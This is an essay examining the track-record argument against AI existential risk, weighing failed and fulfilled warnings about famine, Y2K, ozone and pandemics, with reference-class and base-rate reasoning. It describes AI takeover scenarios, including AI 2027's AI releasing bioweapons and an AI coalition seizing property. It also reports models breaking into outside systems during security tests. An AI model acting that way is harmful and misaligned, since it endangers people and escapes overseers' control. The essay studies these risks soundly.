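# The "Doomsayers Have Always Been Wrong" Argument Against AI Existential Risk

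## What the argument says and who makes it

Some AI researchers, forecasters and writers warn that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. A common reply, the track-record argument, is that this warning deserves little credence because the world has carried on after earlier predictions of its end. People have made such predictions since at least the Hebrew prophets, and in the last century they cited overpopulation, resource shortages and a computer bug. Eminent scientists and strangers on social media both make the argument, usually in a sentence or two, and they don't all mean the same thing by it.

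The warnings concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A war that kills fifty million people is not an existential catastrophe if the survivors can rebuild. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, illustrates what people fear. In one of its endings, an AI that people believed was safe releases biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030, then sends drones after the survivors. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who coauthored the scenario, has put the chance that AI will extinguish humanity at between one in five and one in three.

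Forecasters distinguish two ways of arriving at a number like that. Suppose a couple want to know how long their new kitchen will take. They can list the jobs, guess the days for each and add them up. This is the inside view, forecasting from the details and causes of the case itself. Or they can ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took, which is the outside view, forecasting from the outcomes of similar past cases. The neighbours' kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases the couple group with their own to predict how long it will take. If eight of ten kitchens ran late, the base rate of lateness (how often the outcome occurred in the reference class) is 80%.

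People who make the track-record argument take an outside view of doom. They group the warning about AI with earlier warnings and judge it by the base rate at which those came true, which they put at or near zero.

### A single example: coffee

The simplest form of the argument uses only one past case. Daniel Jeffries, a technology writer, posted a thread on the coffee panics of earlier centuries, when rulers feared that coffee houses would foster revolution. His point was that coffee had turned out fine, and he left readers to draw their own conclusion about AI. Yann LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, has also compared fears of AI doom to fears of coffee, according to the blog post *the doomers were right*.

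LeCun gave a fuller list of past fears in a March 2024 podcast interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said people had feared that electricity would kill everyone and that nobody would be able to breathe on a train going faster than 50 kilometres an hour. Newspapers, he said, had blamed jazz and comic books for unemployment, or for young people no longer wanting to work. He called all this "knee-jerk reactions" to change. His host also read out LeCun's satire about the ballpoint pen, in which alarmed citizens demand a ban because people could write hate speech with it, and a pencil magnate calls for licences. LeCun was still making such comparisons in June 2026, when he likened a US block on foreigners' use of two Anthropic models to a ban on the printing press, as TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reported.

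Alexander wrote a sharp reply to the coffee argument in 2024. He parodied it as reasoning that because a foolish person once wrongly denied that halibut were fish, AI is a fish. He argued that one failed warning proves almost nothing, because everybody already knew that somebody, at some time, had worried about something harmless.

The more useful part of his reply concerns how the example was found. Somebody who goes looking for a false alarm will find one whether false alarms make up half of all past warnings or 95% of them, so the find does nothing to tell those two worlds apart. A warning drawn at random would be different. It would turn out false with probability 0.95 in one world and 0.5 in the other, so a single draw would favour the first world by a factor of about two. That is real evidence, though not much of it, and nobody picked coffee at random. (The coffee case is also shaky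 on its facts. Rulers feared that coffee houses would breed rebels, and *the doomers were right* points out that they did.)

Alexander then noticed that his own side argues in the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who takes AI risk seriously, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. Alexander had thought this a helpful caution against dismissing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Put unkindly, though, the argument is that experts once called something impossible and it was possible, so superintelligence is possible too. He concluded that an example of this sort is at most a reason to give up complete certainty, which hardly anyone in the dispute claims. This undercuts Russell's anecdote but doesn't make the coffee argument any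 stronger.

LeCun's case against AI doom rests on more than past fears about trains and jazz. In the same interview, he argued that machine intelligence will arrive gradually, that evolution gave social species a desire to dominate that engineers need not copy, and that safety will improve by trial and correction, as it did with jet engines. These are inside-view arguments, so their strength does not depend on whether people ever feared trains.

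### Induction from the whole record

An obvious way to repair the argument is to cite every case instead of just one. *Will AI Destroy the World?*, a Substack post, does roughly this and concludes that catastrophic predictions about new technologies consistently "overestimate harms and underestimate adaptation." But four of its five examples are people who wrongly predicted that a technology would come to little, not people who predicted a catastrophe. Ken Olsen saw no reason for anyone to have a computer at home, Clifford Stoll called the internet overhyped, Paul Krugman expected the internet to matter no more than the fax machine, and Steve Ballmer gave the iPhone no chance. Only the fifth example, the 1960s panic over automation and mass unemployment, is a failed warning of harm.

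In 2010, taw, a user of the rationalist forum LessWrong, made a more careful inductive argument by applying the outside view to beliefs popular on the forum. One of these was the singularity, a point at which machine intelligence transforms the world beyond recognition. Taw classed it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and gave that class a "consistent 0% success rate." Taw gave the same rate to beliefs in nearly omnipotent beings, good or evil, and a tiny but perhaps nonzero rate to predictions that depend on technology nobody is close to having.

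Taw conceded that the right reference class can be hard to find, but held that even a rough one is far more reliable than a guess that ignores similar cases. Taw said readers who still expected superhuman AI could accept the very low probability, produce another convincing reference class in which such things often come true, or describe a type of situation in which the outside view goes badly wrong and show that AI was such a case.

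This argument is much better than the one about coffee. It claims to cover a whole class, so nobody can dismiss it as one cherry-picked example, and opponents can see what would answer it. It also proves more than people who quote it against AI doom tend to want, because Taw's class includes utopias as well as apocalypses. If a zero success rate discredits the prediction that AI will kill everyone, it also discredits the prediction that AI will end disease and poverty.

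The other difficulty is that the figure of zero depends on which predictions are included in the class. Alexander considered this version too, in the form "the world is never destroyed, so doomsday prophecies have a terrible record." He objected that the stock examples, overpopulation and global cooling, were predictions that many people would die, not that everyone would. Some disasters in that wider class did happen, including the Second World War and AIDS. He also pointed to dangers that people took too lightly until the harm was done, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. Anyone using the rule "most scares come to nothing" therefore has to show that false alarms outnumber ignored dangers, and Alexander doubted that anybody had done the count, or could. His demand is fair, but it is a stronger objection to the loose rule about scares than to taw's argument, because taw had at least named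 a class and a rate.

### Why people would keep predicting doom

In a 2018 newspaper essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, Steven Pinker offered an explanation of why false prophecies of doom keep coming. He wrote that nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the extinctions, so an expert who gives a rare catastrophe a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001 is really reporting their own confidence. Statistical models of past wars or cyberattacks are of limited help, because data on the most extreme events are too sparse and irregular to support an estimate.

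Two biases raise people's estimates of the risk. Availability bias is the habit of judging an event likely because it comes easily to mind, and the end of the world comes to mind very easily. Pinker counts more than 250 Hollywood films about it. Negativity bias is the tendency to give bad things more weight than good ones. Predicting disaster also brings a social reward, because it makes commentators look serious and responsible, while more measured commentators look complacent.

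Pinker added that false alarms can themselves do damage. Fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons served to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He also argued that people can worry about only so much, so exotic scenarios may distract them from climate change or nuclear war, or they may simply despair. He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the outlook was so grim that they had to focus on looking after themselves and their loved ones.

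The damage from false alarms is a good reason to be careful about raising one, but it has no bearing on whether this one is false. The biases do have some bearing, because if experts reliably overstate such risks, their estimates should be discounted. It is hard to say by how much, and Alexander's general complaint about arguments from bias, that there is usually an opposite bias, applies here. People also ignore dangers that are frightening to think about or expensive to fix.

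Pinker takes some warnings of catastrophe seriously. He calls climate change and nuclear war real and unsolved, and he says the Y2K panic, over a date bug in old software, doesn't discredit all such warnings. He groups AI with Y2K because he finds the AI scenarios incoherent. Some, he argues, rest on confusing intelligence with a will to dominate. Others require engineers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but stupid enough to give it control of the world without testing it. He therefore judges each threat on its specifics first, then uses the long history of failed prophecy to help explain why clever people believe in the ones he has rejected.

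In September 2026, after Alexander challenged him to a public debate, Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined the debate and stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous." That November the science writer Michael Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, had him on a podcast to discuss, among other things, where precise-sounding odds of extinction come from, which Pinker had complained about in 2018. The first of the open letter's four arguments, though, is about what intelligence is. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can only know what observation and experiment have taught it.

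Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered by examining Pinker's own track record. By his account, Pinker had doubted since 2019 that AI would get much smarter than it already was. In 2022 Pinker guessed, and Alexander disagreed, that larger versions of GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, would keep failing sums such as two trophies plus one. In 2023 Pinker doubted that the technology would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could do the sum, and by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved Navier–Stokes, a famous open problem about fluid flow. These mistakes concern how capable AI would become, and a capable AI might still be harmless, but they are a problem for anyone who wants to settle the matter by asking which side has been wrong before.

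### The strongest version

The argument is at its best when it borrows from taw and Pinker and leaves the coffee out. It then has three premises:

1. Past warnings of catastrophe failed.
2. Warnings about AI belong with them.
3. The surviving record is a fair guide to how often such warnings come true.

If all three premises hold, a warning of AI catastrophe is probably false, and anyone who believes it needs strong evidence about AI in particular. The argument takes its overall form from Taw's induction. The biases Pinker describes support the second premise, because they would produce alarming predictions about AI whether or not AI was dangerous, just as they did with earlier scares. Neither gives much support to the third premise. If a prediction of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be around to record it.

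If someone collected 200 past warnings and found that every one had failed, the observed success rate would be 0%. It would still be rash to give the next warning no chance of being right, just as three tails in a row do not prove that a coin has no heads. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a standard way to estimate how low a probability to assign in such cases, called the rule of succession.

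Assume that every warning in the class has the same unknown chance *p* of coming true and that, before looking at the record, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A long run of failures therefore shifts the weight towards small values of *p* without ever ruling them all out. The chance for the next case is the average of *p* under those weights:

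∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

For 200 failures this gives 1/202, or about 0.5%. Ten failures would give 8.3%, and a thousand about 0.1%. Half a per cent is small, but it is not negligible when the outcome is everyone's death, and it applies to each new warning. Under the same assumptions, the chance that at least one of the next twenty warnings comes true is about 9%.

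The starting assumption favours the doomsayer, since with no record at all the rule gives any warning an even chance of coming true. A more sceptical starting point would put the answer below 0.5%. Correcting other errors would raise it. The rule treats the 200 cases as separate trials, but if 100 of them are preachers who all relied on the same verse of Revelation, those 100 count as something closer to one case. That leaves 101 cases and doubles the answer to about 1%. Above all, the rule assumes that nothing known about the AI warning distinguishes it from the other 200, and the arithmetic can't test that assumption.

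Even if one accepts all of this, 0.5% is only the forecast's starting point. Raising it to Alexander's lower figure of one in five would take evidence about AI that is about fifty times as likely to appear if the warning is true as if it is false, since the odds have to rise from 1:201 to 1:4. For his higher figure, one in three, the evidence would have to be about a hundred times as likely.

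## Past warnings that failed and past warnings that came true

The first premise of the track-record argument is that past warnings of catastrophe failed. Many did, but a predicted disaster may fail to arrive either because it was never coming or because people listened and prevented it. The forecaster was wrong about the danger only in the first case. Four well-known warnings, about famine, old software, the ozone layer and pandemics, had quite different outcomes.

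### Famine

*The Population Bomb* (1968), by the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich and his wife Anne, predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Early editions opened with the claim that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over." The Ehrlichs wrote that no crash programme could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. They didn't see how India could feed another 200 million people by 1980, and they supported a proposal to end food aid to countries they considered beyond help, including India.

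The death rate fell instead, from about 13 per thousand people a year in the decade after 1965 to about 10 in the late 1980s. World population more than doubled, and calories per person rose by about a quarter. Famines often killed more than ten million people a decade until the 1960s, and have since killed one or two million a decade, according to Our World in Data (2025). Ehrlich suggested in 2009 that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968. That toll is horrifying, but it covers forty years, and he had predicted that conditions would worsen sharply within ten or twenty.

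The Ehrlichs had assumed that population would keep growing exponentially while food production was close to its limit. Farmers then raised their yields, and according to Pinker, people had fewer children as they escaped poverty and illiteracy. Food supply also became a less important cause of famine, and Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) attributes most recent famines to politics, especially wars and governments that keep food from reaching people. *Nature*'s *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) concludes that his emphasis on population growth has not proved justified. It also recalls that Ehrlich chose five raw materials and bet the economist Julian Simon that their prices would rise, but all five prices fell.

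The Ehrlichs argued, in part, that warnings like theirs had led people to act in time. This is a poor defence, because they had said that action could no longer prevent the deaths, and Indian farmers were already planting the new high-yield wheat when the book came out. The forecast of famine failed, but the warning did have effects. According to the obituary, it helped spread access to contraception and also encouraged mass sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China.

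### The millennium bug

In the early decades of computing, programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many programs could not tell 2000 from 1900. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) recounts that as 2000 approached, people feared that power and water supplies would fail and that banks would lose their records, wiping out both savings and debts. Pinker puts the worldwide cost of repairs at a hundred billion dollars. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

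Pinker thinks the Y2K repairs deserve about as much credit for the lack of disaster as elephant repellent does for a lack of elephants. He says many countries and small businesses did nothing to prepare and had no problems either. This is the right sort of evidence, because if places that skipped the repairs did just as well, the repairs probably weren't what prevented problems elsewhere.

Y2K did cause some problems, however. Nextgov's *Y2K global glitch list complete* (2000) reported on a worldwide list of failures that included minor faults at two Spanish nuclear reactors and faulty credit card transactions. Court computers in Venice and Naples gave some prisoners release dates in January 1900. A botched Y2K repair, rather than the bug itself, stopped a US ground station from processing data from five spy satellites. In Sheffield, a computer got the ages of pregnant women wrong until somebody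 noticed in May, and 154 of them received incorrect estimates of their risk of having a child with Down syndrome. Two had abortions as a result, and four who had been told their risk was low gave birth to babies with the condition.

These harms were real but nowhere near the collapse of civilisation. The question is how much worse things would have been without the repairs. Bruce McConnell, who directed the UN-backed International Y2K Cooperation Center, said the work had averted significant disruption to everyday life in many parts of the world (USINFO, 2000). John Koskinen, the White House coordinator, had an answer to Pinker's point about unprepared countries. He told the Office of International Information Programs (2000) that developing countries depended less on digital technology and could use lessons that others had already learned. Both men had run the effort, so one would expect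 them to say this, as one would of the elephant-repellent salesman in Pinker's story.

Koskinen's explanation also works better for poor countries than for Italy and Spain. Experts had described both as seriously behind only six months before the cooperation centre forecast limited disruption. An analyst quoted by Computerworld called the idea that they were suddenly ready "ridiculous." Yet they too had only minor faults. They may have benefited from software that suppliers had already fixed for customers elsewhere, in which case they don't show what happens without repairs. Even so, a late and hurried effort seems to have been enough.

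Both sides are partly right about Y2K, which counts as roughly half a failed warning. The bug was real, and fixing it prevented a good deal of trouble, but the predicted apocalypse was probably never going to happen, and some of the money spent on preventing it achieved very little.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later tightened it until CFC production had almost stopped. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

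In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world in which CFCs were never regulated and production kept growing by 3% a year. In their model, two-thirds of the world's ozone is gone by 2065, and the radiation that causes sunburn more than doubles in northern mid-latitude summers. The US Environmental Protection Agency has estimated that protecting the ozone layer prevents about 443 million skin cancers and about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

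These figures depend on decades of growth that might not have happened, and companies might have given up CFCs anyway once the damage became obvious. But the ozone case is still the clearest example of a self-defeating warning, which fails as a prediction because people act on it. It would be odd to call the warning a false alarm, and Pinker doesn't treat it as one. He lists the ozone hole among the global challenges that the world has dealt with.

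A crude tally would count a warning as a failure if the disaster didn't come, even if the warning led people to prevent it. This mistakes "this will happen unless we stop it" for "this will happen." A related mistake, sometimes called the preparedness paradox, is to conclude that precautions were unnecessary because little harm occurred.

Anyone whose prediction of disaster failed can claim that the warning prevented it. Sometimes this claim can be checked. Scientists had measured the damage to the ozone layer before the treaty, understood the chemistry, and could watch chlorine levels decline afterwards. The Ehrlichs had no comparable evidence. Y2K is an intermediate case, because the faults were easy to demonstrate but the predicted chain of disasters was not.

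### Pandemics

James Lewis, a technology specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. His examples in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* include a pundit's 2019 forecast of a pandemic that would quickly kill "tens of millions of people." Lewis replies that Covid-19 killed 7 million over three years.

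Governments reported roughly seven million Covid deaths, but many countries did little testing and some register deaths poorly. Statisticians therefore estimate excess deaths, which are the deaths beyond the number expected in normal years. The World Health Organization's estimate for 2020 and 2021 alone is 14.9 million, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. Countries had reported 5.4 million Covid deaths over the same two years. The two measures don't count quite the same thing, because excess deaths include people who died because hospitals were full, but the higher figure is a better guide to the pandemic's death toll.

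"Tens of millions" most naturally means at least twenty million, so the forecast still looks somewhat high compared with the WHO's two-year figure. Other warnings overshot by more. In September 2019, for example, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an international panel of health experts and officials, warned of a respiratory pandemic that would kill 50 to 80 million people.

Vaccines account for part of the gap. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London used excess deaths to estimate that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year. Adding that to the WHO's figure gives a toll without vaccines of more than thirty million. The sum is rough because the two estimates come from different models and cover slightly different periods, but it suggests that the 2019 pundit had a fair idea of how bad an unchecked pandemic could be.

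The pandemic began within about a year of this forecast, yet Lewis includes the forecast alongside the zombie apocalypse in a list of catastrophes "none of which ever occurred." Governments would have done well to take the warning more seriously.

### Small harms and large ones

Other dangers received too little warning. Alexander adds al-Qaeda and the painkiller OxyContin to the examples of tobacco and leaded petrol. These don't appear in lists of failed prophecies because people worried too little about them.

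The October 2025 essay *the doomers were right* reassesses warnings that people now laugh at and finds many of them partly correct, including the one about coffee houses. Books, for instance, did lead people to value memorisation less. The people who gave such warnings often correctly predicted that something they cared about would disappear. Their descendants find the warnings silly because they no longer care about what was lost.

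Readers of the essay objected that this is cherry-picking in the other direction. One pointed out that predictions of the Rapture keep failing, and that Dungeons & Dragons did not lead its players to Satanism. This reader said that finding out whether people overestimate the threat from new things would require an unbiased set of cases. Another reader complained that the essay mixes up two kinds of doomsayer, because its examples are warnings like the one that books will ruin our memories, which is a much smaller claim than the AI risk warning that everyone will die.

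A defender replied that the essay was only disputing a general impression that doomsayers are always wrong. It does that well enough, since a few good counterexamples refute "always." They are much weaker evidence against the claim that doomsayers are usually wrong, and the fact that books changed how people use their memories gives little reason to expect human extinction.

### What a list of failures leaves out

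Suppose somebody did collect every warning and found that 95% had failed. It would be natural to conclude that warnings are nearly worthless, but this doesn't follow. Imagine 1,000 possible threats, of which 10 are real. People raise the alarm about 9 of the real ones, and also about 190 of the others. (The numbers are invented, and the point doesn't depend on them.)

| | Threat is real | Threat is not real | Total |
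|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Someone warns | 9 | 190 | 199 |
| Nobody warns | 1 | 800 | 801 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

In this imaginary world, 190 of the 199 warnings fail, or about 95%. But a threat that somebody has warned about still has a 9 in 199 chance of being real, or about 4.5%, compared with 1% for a threat picked at random and 1 in 801, or about 0.1%, for one that nobody has warned about. People warn about 90% of real threats and only 19% of unreal ones, so a warning multiplies the odds of disaster by nearly five.

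Suppose instead that the doomsayers raise the same 190 false alarms but catch only 2 of the 10 real threats. Their failure rate is 99%, and the chance of disaster after one of their warnings is about 1%, the same as before it. The two groups differ only in how many real threats they caught, but that makes the first group's warnings useful and the second group's worthless. Anyone reading a list of embarrassing predictions would see little difference between their failure rates of 95% and 99%.

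A list of failures includes only the 190 warnings that failed. To judge how much evidence a warning provides, one also needs to know how often people warned about real dangers and how often they gave no warning about harmless things, which nobody records.

The sceptic is right that 4.5% is small and that most warnings in the table are false. A person who hears one of these warnings and knows nothing else should expect it to be false. But they should also be more worried than they were before they heard it, and if investigating takes little effort and the threat would be terrible if real, they should investigate. To justify ignoring a warning because most warnings fail, the sceptic has to show that people warn about unreal threats nearly as readily as about real ones, and the four cases don't show that.

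### The record of AI warnings

Some critics look only at warnings about AI and accuse AI safety advocates of crying wolf. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, has said that people are starting to discount the advocates' predictions because companies keep releasing systems and the world has not ended.

Some past alarms look premature. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, out of concern that people would use it for disinformation or other harmful purposes. It released the model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, published a report that classed models trained with as few as 10²³ operations as potential existential risks if seriously misaligned. Companies had already released models above that line. Neither case was a failed prediction of extinction,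 since OpenAI was worried about much smaller harms and The Future Society was proposing where strict rules should begin. Still, someone who heard that a model might be dangerous and then used it for everyday tasks could reasonably trust the next alarm a bit less.

Pessimists Archive (2023), a project that collects old scares about new technology, makes the sharpest version of the charge by comparing Ehrlich with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. It quotes Ehrlich's claim that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come" alongside Yudkowsky's remark that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. It then asks how long the world would have to go on before Yudkowsky admitted he was wrong, and predicts that he never will.

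Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to say when he expects the catastrophe, and a forecast without a date can be postponed indefinitely. But for the same reason, critics can't yet count it as a failure. Even his remark about kindergarten children can't be checked until about 2027 or 2028, and it didn't firmly predict that they would die. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, is another target of the charge. He said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so that forecast could still come true as late as 2043.

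One writer worried about AI risk asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already proved false. Nobody supplied one that met the writer's admittedly high bar. This is weak evidence, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them agreed with the writer. But critics who say doomsayers have always been wrong seldom cite a failed prediction of this kind, and they probably would if they had a good one.

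Some of the smaller warnings have come true. Researchers had long warned that a capable AI might cause unintended harm while pursuing a task it was given. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. This makes it hard to argue that every AI warning has been baseless, though a break-in during a test is very far from human extinction.

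The extinction claims themselves remain untested, and the time that has passed without a catastrophe is only slight evidence against them. Suppose that at the start of 2023 someone put the chance of AI killing everyone within twenty years at 20%, spread evenly over the period. Four years without a catastrophe should lower that to about 17%. Someone who had been certain that the end would come by 2025 would have to give up the prediction.

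## Whether AI belongs with past false alarms

The second premise of the track-record argument puts warnings about AI in the same class as the warnings that failed. Taw used the outside view to arrive at a zero success rate for beliefs in a coming new world. Good experimental evidence supports that way of forecasting, but most of it is about students handing in their work.

### The planning experiments

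Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked psychology students at a Canadian university when they would submit their final-year theses. Their best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but the theses took 55.5 days on average. Fewer than a third of the students finished by their best-guess date. The students also predicted how long they would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and the average of those guesses, 48.6 days, was still too short.

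In *Planning Fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2007) recounts a study of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. They had also told researchers that they finished similar work in the past one day before the deadline, so a forecast based only on that answer would have been exactly right. Planning in detail can make forecasts worse. People who described where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

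Another experiment in the 1994 paper gave less clear results. The researchers set 123 students a one-hour computer tutorial, due in one or two weeks. Recalling past assignments didn't reduce the students' optimism unless they also had to describe how this assignment might end up being as late as their usual ones. Those students' predictions were still off by about two days, as much as everybody else's, but were no longer consistently too optimistic. Students also said they typically finished about a day before a deadline, yet those who had a week for the tutorial finished almost three days early, so predictions based on their past would have been too pessimistic.

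The outside view therefore corrected people's optimism about their own work without making individual forecasts more precise, and it could mislead even when the reference class was short student assignments. It would take a further argument to show that people are too pessimistic about machines built by others.

### Yudkowsky's reply to taw

Yudkowsky used the same experiments against taw. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he argued that the homework forecast can be trusted because there are many past cases, the new case resembles them as closely as they resemble each other, and much the same causes are probably at work in all of them. He compared the new case to drawing one more ball from a barrel after many have already been drawn.

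Taw's class contains religious prophecies and political utopias, which have little in common beyond the expectation of a new world, and AI differs from them at least as much as they differ from each other. An experiment on homework gives no reason to think that averaging over such a varied class works. Yudkowsky also objected to using the outside view to end a discussion, as if further argument about how AI works could only make the forecast worse.

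He is right about the experiments, but taw's class still provides some information. The long run of failed predictions of apocalypse shows that people readily come to believe in them, so the mere fact that many people worry about AI should carry less weight. The record has little bearing on whether a machine that outthinks its designers would be safe, because prophets such as Daniel had no evidence about such machines.

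A sceptic can reply that people are also poor judges of arguments. The Ehrlichs' detailed case for mass famine convinced many readers and was wrong. This is a good reason to discount untested arguments for catastrophe, but it is equally a reason to discount untested arguments that AI will be safe, so it doesn't justify a probability of catastrophe near zero.

Yudkowsky preferred to reason from causes and make "weak, vague predictions", such as that some AI would eventually improve itself very quickly. But causal reasoning about unprecedented machines has no established record of success, and a weak, vague prediction is a poor basis for his later view that building superhuman AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth.

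### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, also takes an outside view of AI but reaches almost the opposite conclusion from taw. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) models two million years of economic history as a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the last. World product, the value of everything people produce, doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and about every 909 years once farming took over. In Hanson's preferred model, industry has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, but the world is still partway through the change to industry, so actual growth is slower. For comparison, he added a period before humans, when the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years.

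Each mode was therefore between about 140 and 250 times faster than the one before. Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would resemble one of these three and divided the doubling time of 6.3 years by each. This gave new doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks, so the economy would double more than twenty times in a year. He thought the change might come within a century.

Three transitions are a small basis for a forecast. Hanson also tried a simpler model, which fitted the historical data nearly as well (an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%). With that model, the same procedure gave possible doubling times from under three weeks to four years. The forecast of faster growth is more believable than the specific number of weeks.

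Taw and Hanson both take the outside view, but taw looks at past beliefs that a new world was coming and finds that none came true. Hanson finds several times when a new world did arrive, so his argument doesn't support the view that nothing much will happen, though some people cite him for it.

Hanson (2023), in *AI risk, again*, doubts that a single AI will suddenly improve itself and take over. He accepts that this is possible but was disappointed that so many people thought it likely, "given how crazy far it seems from our prior experience." He argues that in the earlier transitions, large parts of the world grew together, and no tiny part suddenly exterminated the rest. He also expects the next transition to take roughly a decade, which should leave time for ordinary testing to reveal that an AI is pursuing the wrong goals.

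The earlier transitions look less reassuring when we consider what happened to those left behind. Modern humans began as a small population in Africa, and every other human species has since died out, though some of their genes survive in people today. Farmers took over nearly all the land that hunters had used. These changes were slow relative to a human lifetime, but Hanson's own numbers imply that the next transition would be much faster.

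His case also depends on how intelligence works, which growth rates since the Stone Age can't settle. If intelligence improves through thousands of small advances, rivals can keep up with whoever is ahead, but they may not be able to if one insight can make an enormous difference. He told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that he could change his mind if he saw examples of big, "lumpy" innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or evidence that human brains differ from those of other primates in some important design feature.

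Hanson thinks much of the fear of AI is fear of the future. In his 2023 Quillette essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he attributed it partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change, made worse by ignorance of what future AIs will be like. He also takes some alarming possibilities seriously. A sudden shift to an AI economy could leave most people without a living wage, and most might starve if nobody had arranged insurance or enough charity. A coalition of AIs might also seize human property and kill most people, though Hanson expects law and fear of retaliation to deter this, as they mostly deter humans.

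Hanson never claimed that the outside view should settle the matter alone. In *Parsing The Parable* (2008), he wrote that inside and outside views are "typically of roughly comparable value." He pointed out that uncertainty makes it harder to choose a reference class but also harder to build a causal model, so it is no reason to prefer the inside view. Replying to Yudkowsky in 2010, he said that he had spent a good deal of time on the details of Yudkowsky's case and that it was unfair to accuse him of stopping the conversation. His complaint seems right, since Taw's figure of zero comes much closer to stopping the conversation than anything Hanson wrote.

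### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky calls this sort of dispute reference class tennis, in which each side picks a different reference class and gets the answer it expected. His own class consisted of the origin of life and the arrival of human design alongside evolution, and it suggested that anybody who expects things to carry on roughly as before will look foolish. He didn't think this proved anything. The right class will be obvious once the outcome is known, when it is no longer needed for prediction. If AI takes off suddenly, people will say it resembled the origin of life, and if nothing happens, they will say it resembled the apocalypse of Daniel.

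Daniel Kokotajlo, who later coauthored *AI 2027*, complained in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people no longer agreed on what the term meant. It had originally meant forecasting from the frequency of similar events. By 2021, he wrote, people also used it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias or dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The other uses benefited from the good reputation of the planning experiments, though those experiments didn't support them. He proposed that people drop the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and say what they were actually doing.

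Many people who say that doomsayers have always been wrong would find his advice awkward to follow. Some have a class of cases in mind, but others mostly mean that extinction by AI sounds weird. Weirdness is some evidence against a claim, but it doesn't provide a base rate.

One later reviewer of Kokotajlo's post thought he had gone too far, because people misuse plenty of useful words. Another reader found it helpful to keep the two terms for two broad habits of thought, looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms. Forecasting tournaments offer a more practical defence. A forecaster estimating the chance of a coup in Venezuela has many possible reference classes and no rule for choosing among them, yet good forecasters start from base rates and still do well. The ambiguity is evidently manageable for questions of that kind, but forecasters can learn from many past coups and check their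 predictions within a few years, whereas they have no way to practise predicting human extinction.

Another way round the problem is to try many classes and see how far apart the answers are. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, did this for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most kinds of mental work. For each class he estimated how often something comparable to extinction occurred, or what share of resources a newcomer took over. He gave less weight to measures he found less informative and averaged the results in more than one way. These are his weighted averages for a fifty-year period:

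| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff measured | Average |
|---|---|---:|
| Newly dominant intelligent species | Share of other species driven extinct | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 3.9% |
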